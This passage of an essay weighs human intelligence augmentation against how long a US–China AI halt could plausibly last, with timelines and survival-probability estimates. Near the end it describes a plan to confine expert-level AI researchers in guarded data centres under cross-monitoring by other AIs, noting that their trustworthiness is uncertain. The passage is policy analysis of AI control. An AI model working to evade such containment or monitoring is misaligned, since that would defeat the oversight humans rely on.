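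| Route | Work starts | Work ends | Halt needed if AI is due in 2030 | Halt needed if AI is due in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult augmentation after a ten-year crash programme | 2037 | 2047 | 17 years | 7 years |
| Adult augmentation after 20 years of research | 2047 | 2057 | 27 | 17 |
| One round of embryo selection in 2027 | 2052 | 2062 | 32 | 22 |
| Strong genetic methods, ready in 2032 to 2037 | 2057 to 2062 | 2067 to 2072 | 37 to 42 | 27 to 32 |
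| Brain emulation | 2068 | 2068 | 38 | 28 |
| Repeated embryo selection, checking each generation as adults | about 2130 | about 2140 | about 110 | about 100 |

The date for emulation is the year when, on Sandberg and Bostrom's slower trend, a computer able to run a fairly detailed human brain would cost $1 million. It assumes that researchers have solved the scanning problems by then. At 100 times normal speed, emulated researchers could do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, so they could finish the work in the year they started. Unaltered copies would have more time to think but no greater ability, so they would help only if ordinary people can eventually solve alignment.

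One round of embryo selection with today's best polygenic score would add only about 7 IQ points, far less than Yudkowsky and Soares want. Enhanced people might start work at 18, as some mathematicians have, which would shorten the genetic routes by seven years.

### How long a halt could last

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that an agreement between the United States and China would hold for more than a decade or two. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the last one between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors might miss 1.5 per cent of AI chips, which would be enough for a secret project to become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years. Training also needs less and less computing power, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to build a dangerous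 AI.

If a treaty had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting 17 years, a 19 per cent chance of lasting 32 and a less than 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 110. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, it would have only about an even chance of lasting 32 years.

Twenty years is therefore a generous limit. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, the only route in the table that fits is a crash programme to enhance adults, and nobody knows whether that would work. If AI is due in 2040, ordinary research on adults fits too, and so does one round of embryo selection if the children start work at 18. Strong genetic methods would fit only if they were ready by 2032 and the children started at 18. Emulation would come eight years too late even on the later forecast. Checking each generation before creating the next is the safest way to go far beyond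 the human range by genetic selection, but it would take longer than any plausible halt.

Governments might not have to halt AI development immediately. If a ten-year halt would delay AI from 2030 to 2040, it could do so whether it began in 2027 or 2029. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But a later halt leaves governments with more dangerous technology to guard. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, fears that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, someone would leak or steal it. He wants a pause in work on new frontier methods until security and alignment improve.

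In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A child conceived in 2027 would still be at school in 2040, and the plan relies on AI researchers instead. It lets AI reach roughly the level of the greatest human experts in the mid-2030s, then holds it there while the AI works on alignment. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a decade would probably not be enough if humans did the research alone.

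*Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that this has "a sort of bootstraps problem", because people would need to know that the AIs doing the research were safe. It proposes keeping them in guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching everything they do, until there is better reason to trust them. If alignment remained unsolved, the agreement would allow the pause to continue, but the pause would face the same pressures as any other long halt. The plan's creators give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen.

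A decade of work by AI researchers could also change the dates in the table. They might speed up the laboratory work on every route, but they couldn't make children grow up faster, so adult augmentation and brain emulation would gain the most.

TsviBT argues that slow routes are worth pursuing even if they will probably be too late. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds a fatal AI, the chance of surviving for 40 years is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent, and for 50 years about 8 per cent. Assuming that augmented people will end the danger once they are ready, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 raises the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. If the annual risk is 10 per cent, the gain is about 1 point.

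The benefit of being ready in 40 years instead of 50 almost disappears on forecasts like Patel's. If there is an even chance of fatal AI within three years and the annual risk stays the same afterwards, being ready earlier helps in only about one case in 10,000. But nobody should be certain of such a forecast. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to a much slower world, with an annual risk of 2 per cent, would still expect a benefit of about 0.8 percentage points. This assumes that the augmented people are sure to succeed. If they had one chance in five, the benefit would be about 0.16 points, or one case in 600.
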